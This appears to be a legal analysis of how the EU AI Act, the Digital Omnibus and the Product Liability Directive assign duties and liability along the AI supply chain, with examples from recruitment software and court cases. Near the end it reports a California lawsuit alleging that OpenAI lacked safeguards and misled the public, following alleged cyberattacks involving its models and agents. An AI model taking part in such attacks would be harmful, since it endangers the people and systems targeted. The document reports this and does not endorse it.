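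HR staff may also use an ordinary office chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this makes the employer a provider. If it does, many employers could have the duties of a software company without knowing it. If it doesn't, an employer could avoid much of the Act by having staff paste CVs into a chatbot instead of buying recruitment software.

Under draft guidance from May 2026, the chatbot's own provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by banning such uses in its terms of service if its examples or general marketing promote them, according to datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

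### The amended duty to cooperate

Article 25 covers the help a provider needs from other companies when it builds on their technology. The EU amended the article through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July 2026. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an analysis for the law firm's clients, counts this amendment among the most important changes and predicts that contracts along the supply chain will matter more.

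The official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, does make the duties more explicit:

- If somebody turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider already had to cooperate with them. The text now specifies that this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, where relevant.
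- The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers already had to agree in writing on the information, access and other help that the provider needs. The text now mentions suppliers of AI models by name.
- National authorities can now fine companies for breaching either duty.

The fines are the biggest change. Model suppliers probably had to cooperate already, because the original Act covered suppliers of "components", but it set no EU-wide fine for refusing. The maximum is now €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A developer with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million, and a recruitment start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

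In March, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported that Parliament's officials wanted to extend the duty to model developers and punish breaches. But the final text provides fines for "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention companies that supply only tools or computing power. The definition clearly covers model developers, but a host could argue that it doesn't cover hosts.

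The original provider of a system can also avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 has no such exception for a company that supplies part of a high-risk product.

### The delay until December 2027

None of these duties apply to recruitment software yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) moved the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, including Article 25, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. The law attributes the delay to technical standards that weren't ready and member states that were late in setting up their authorities.

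The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and continue to apply, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. So for now, a developer may have to tell an application maker about a model's weaknesses, but the Act doesn't require the application maker to address them.

According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, systems on the market before the new date will have to comply only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. The rule depends on the date of the first sale, so a company could launch recruitment software in November 2027 and keep selling it to new customers for years without complying. Software for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

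It may be hard to leave an AI service unchanged for that long. When OpenAI retires a model, normally with a promised six months' notice, an application maker may have to switch to a new one. If the new model rates applicants very differently, the switch might count as a substantial modification and end the exemption. An application maker that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can avoid this problem by never updating the model. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to keep an old model even when a better one is available.

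The amending law also affects who supervises a product. If one company develops both the model and the recruitment software, the EU's AI Office supervises both. If the software runs on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises the software and the AI Office supervises the model. A national authority that can't get the information it needs about a model can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The applicant can complain to the national authority without knowing who developed the model.

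### Agreements with unknown suppliers

An application maker has to know who its supplier is before the two can sign a written agreement. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that application makers often won't know who their suppliers are.

Suppose a recruitment company builds its product on an agent that uses models from four developers and calls six web services. If the company needed an agreement with every supplier, it would need 11, including one with the agent's vendor. The company might not know who developed the models, and the agent might choose the web services only while running. The provider of a web service might not know that recruitment software was using the service.

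Schnurr recommends passing the information along the chain instead. The recruitment company would sign an agreement only with the agent's vendor, and the vendor would get what it needed from its own suppliers. This is far more practical, and it uses contracts that already exist. But as Schnurr acknowledges, Article 25 barely specifies what the vendor's suppliers owe the vendor. One uncooperative company could therefore block the information.

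Schnurr would also limit the duty to cooperate to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This would exempt a web service company that is unaware of the product, but it could also exempt a developer whose model reaches the application maker through a cloud company. The outcome might depend on how the companies drafted their contracts. Anthropic told investors that it contracts directly with customers who buy through cloud marketplaces, so it might have a duty to cooperate where a developer with different contracts wouldn't.

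Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series that published both of Schnurr's papers, though Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the content. Large suppliers would benefit from a narrow reading of Article 25, but the practical difficulties are real.

Open-weight models are a harder case. Article 25 exempts free and open-source components from the requirement for a written agreement, but not general-purpose models. A developer that has only put its weights on a website therefore seems to need a written agreement with anyone who builds a high-risk product on them. An application maker that downloads the weights gets a licence, but probably has nobody to negotiate with. On a literal reading, both companies could be in breach. The AI Office can recommend standard contract terms, which might help if they allow a developer to publish its side of the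 agreement with the weights.

### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act doesn't entitle the applicant to compensation. The Product Liability Directive does deal with compensation and, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

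The Directive treats software as a product, which settles a long argument. The recital reproduced by Lexaris confirms that this applies even if customers only use the software through the cloud. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, also lists AI systems and intangible components, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially.

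As an example, suppose a health app built on a rented model tells someone with meningitis to stay at home, and they lose their hearing. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a claim could go like this:

1. The patient sues the app's maker. They can also sue the model's developer as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the app defective. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either.
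2. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence that they hold, with safeguards for trade secrets.
3. If a company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
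4. The case may still be too hard to prove because the technology is so complex. The court can then presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that what they can't prove is likely.
5. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Disclosure would greatly help someone who doesn't know how a model works, but a company can disclose only what it still has. If a host deleted a patient's conversation after 30 days, the court might have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

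The host may be liable too, because the Directive's definition of a component includes digital services that a product can't work without. In this respect the Directive covers hosts better than the AI Act does.

Companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to the patient, though the limits in their contracts may still apply between the companies. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects they introduce later through updates. This partly addresses the complaint by Cobbe and colleagues that providers keep control of their services while denying responsibility for them.

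However, the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, except for the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes.

Under the Directive's recitals, financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination isn't enough by itself for a claim. A wrongly rejected applicant therefore can't normally use the Directive, because their loss is the chance of a job. An applicant who developed medically recognised depression might have an argument, but would have to show that a defect in the software caused the illness.

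The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove claims based on fault, and gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Job applicants are left with national law, data protection law and equality law. Under EU equality law, a court can presume discrimination if the applicant establishes facts that suggest it, and the employer then has to prove otherwise. This doesn't help someone who received a low rating because the software garbled their PDF, unless the fault particularly affected people of their age, sex or ethnicity.

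### Court cases outside the EU

Courts elsewhere have mostly had to apply older laws. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites cases against a company that used a chatbot, one that sold recruitment software and one that developed models.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot wrongly said they could claim the discount after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

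The passenger didn't need to know who had supplied the chatbot or why it made the mistake. This supports the view that the deployer is the best company to sue. But the case was a small claim before a tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. The passenger also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which is more evidence than a rejected applicant usually has.

*Mobley v Workday* is closer to the recruitment example. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to its software.

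In May 2025 the court also gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither decision found that the software discriminates. But if the argument succeeds, applicants in the United States will be able to sue an application maker with which they have no contract. The same argument would be harder to use against the developer of the underlying model, since employers haven't delegated anything to that developer directly.

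California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The case follows alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents, including one in July that affected Hugging Face.

The allegations concern OpenAI's own conduct, so California doesn't have to trace a fault through a chain of customers. The case could lead to better safeguards throughout OpenAI's business, but it is unlikely to decide who pays when another company's product assesses someone wrongly. The court has yet to rule.

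The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, consulted in early 2026 on a draft legal statement about liability for AI harms in England and Wales. The draft started from the position that AI has no legal personality, so any liability has to fall on a person or a company. It then applied the ordinary rules of contract and negligence to decide which one. Such statements don't bind the courts, although English judges have relied on an earlier one about cryptoassets.

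Ordinary negligence law works better for injuries than for lost income. Someone who has suffered only financial loss usually has to show that the defendant assumed responsibility towards them, and a developer that has never heard of the applicant will deny this. It is also unclear whether Britain's product liability law, which dates from 1987, covers software supplied over the internet.

### Whether companies can meet their duties

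Most of the duties in the final Act are more realistic than those in the draft that Cobbe and colleagues criticised, but companies can't always meet them:

| Duty | Who has it | Can they meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the model's abilities and limits | Developer | Yes in general, but not for every possible use |
| Ensure that training data are suitable | Application maker | Only with the developer's help, if the developer trained the model |
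| Test the finished product | Application maker | Yes, though it may have to repeat the tests when the model changes |
| Sign agreements with suppliers | Application maker and suppliers | With direct suppliers, but often not with companies further up the chain |
| Oversee the system | Employer | Yes, if staff have enough time and training |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Application maker and employer | Yes, for the logs they control |
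| Explain the decision to the applicant | Employer | Yes, because the explanation can be quite basic |

The training data duty comes closest to the one Cobbe and colleagues criticised. High-risk systems that depend on training must use relevant and sufficiently representative data. An application maker that rents a model didn't choose the data and can't inspect them. It might argue that the duty covers only data it uses itself, but then nobody would have to show that the developer's data were suitable for judging job applicants. The developer has to document its data, but not for that purpose.

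Schnurr suggests that developers could show confidential information to a regulator or a trusted third party, who would check it and give the application maker only the conclusion. This would protect trade secrets and give the application maker a conclusion it could rely on. Article 25 doesn't currently provide for this, because suppliers owe their help to the provider of the high-risk system. The companies could agree to use a third party, but sending the information to a regulator would probably need official guidance.

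A company can comply with the duty to keep logs without preserving the most useful evidence. The employer may still have the ratings long after the host has deleted the prompts. An application maker that expects complaints could keep its own copy of each prompt, with the name of the model and the date.

An applicant who believes that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their fundamental rights can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. The EU didn't postpone this right, but the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so applicants probably can't use it yet. When they can, an employer might reply that the software rated the application a poor match because it didn't find a required skill, and that a recruiter agreed. The employer could give that answer without knowing why the software missed the skill,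 but the applicant would at least learn which part of the CV to dispute.
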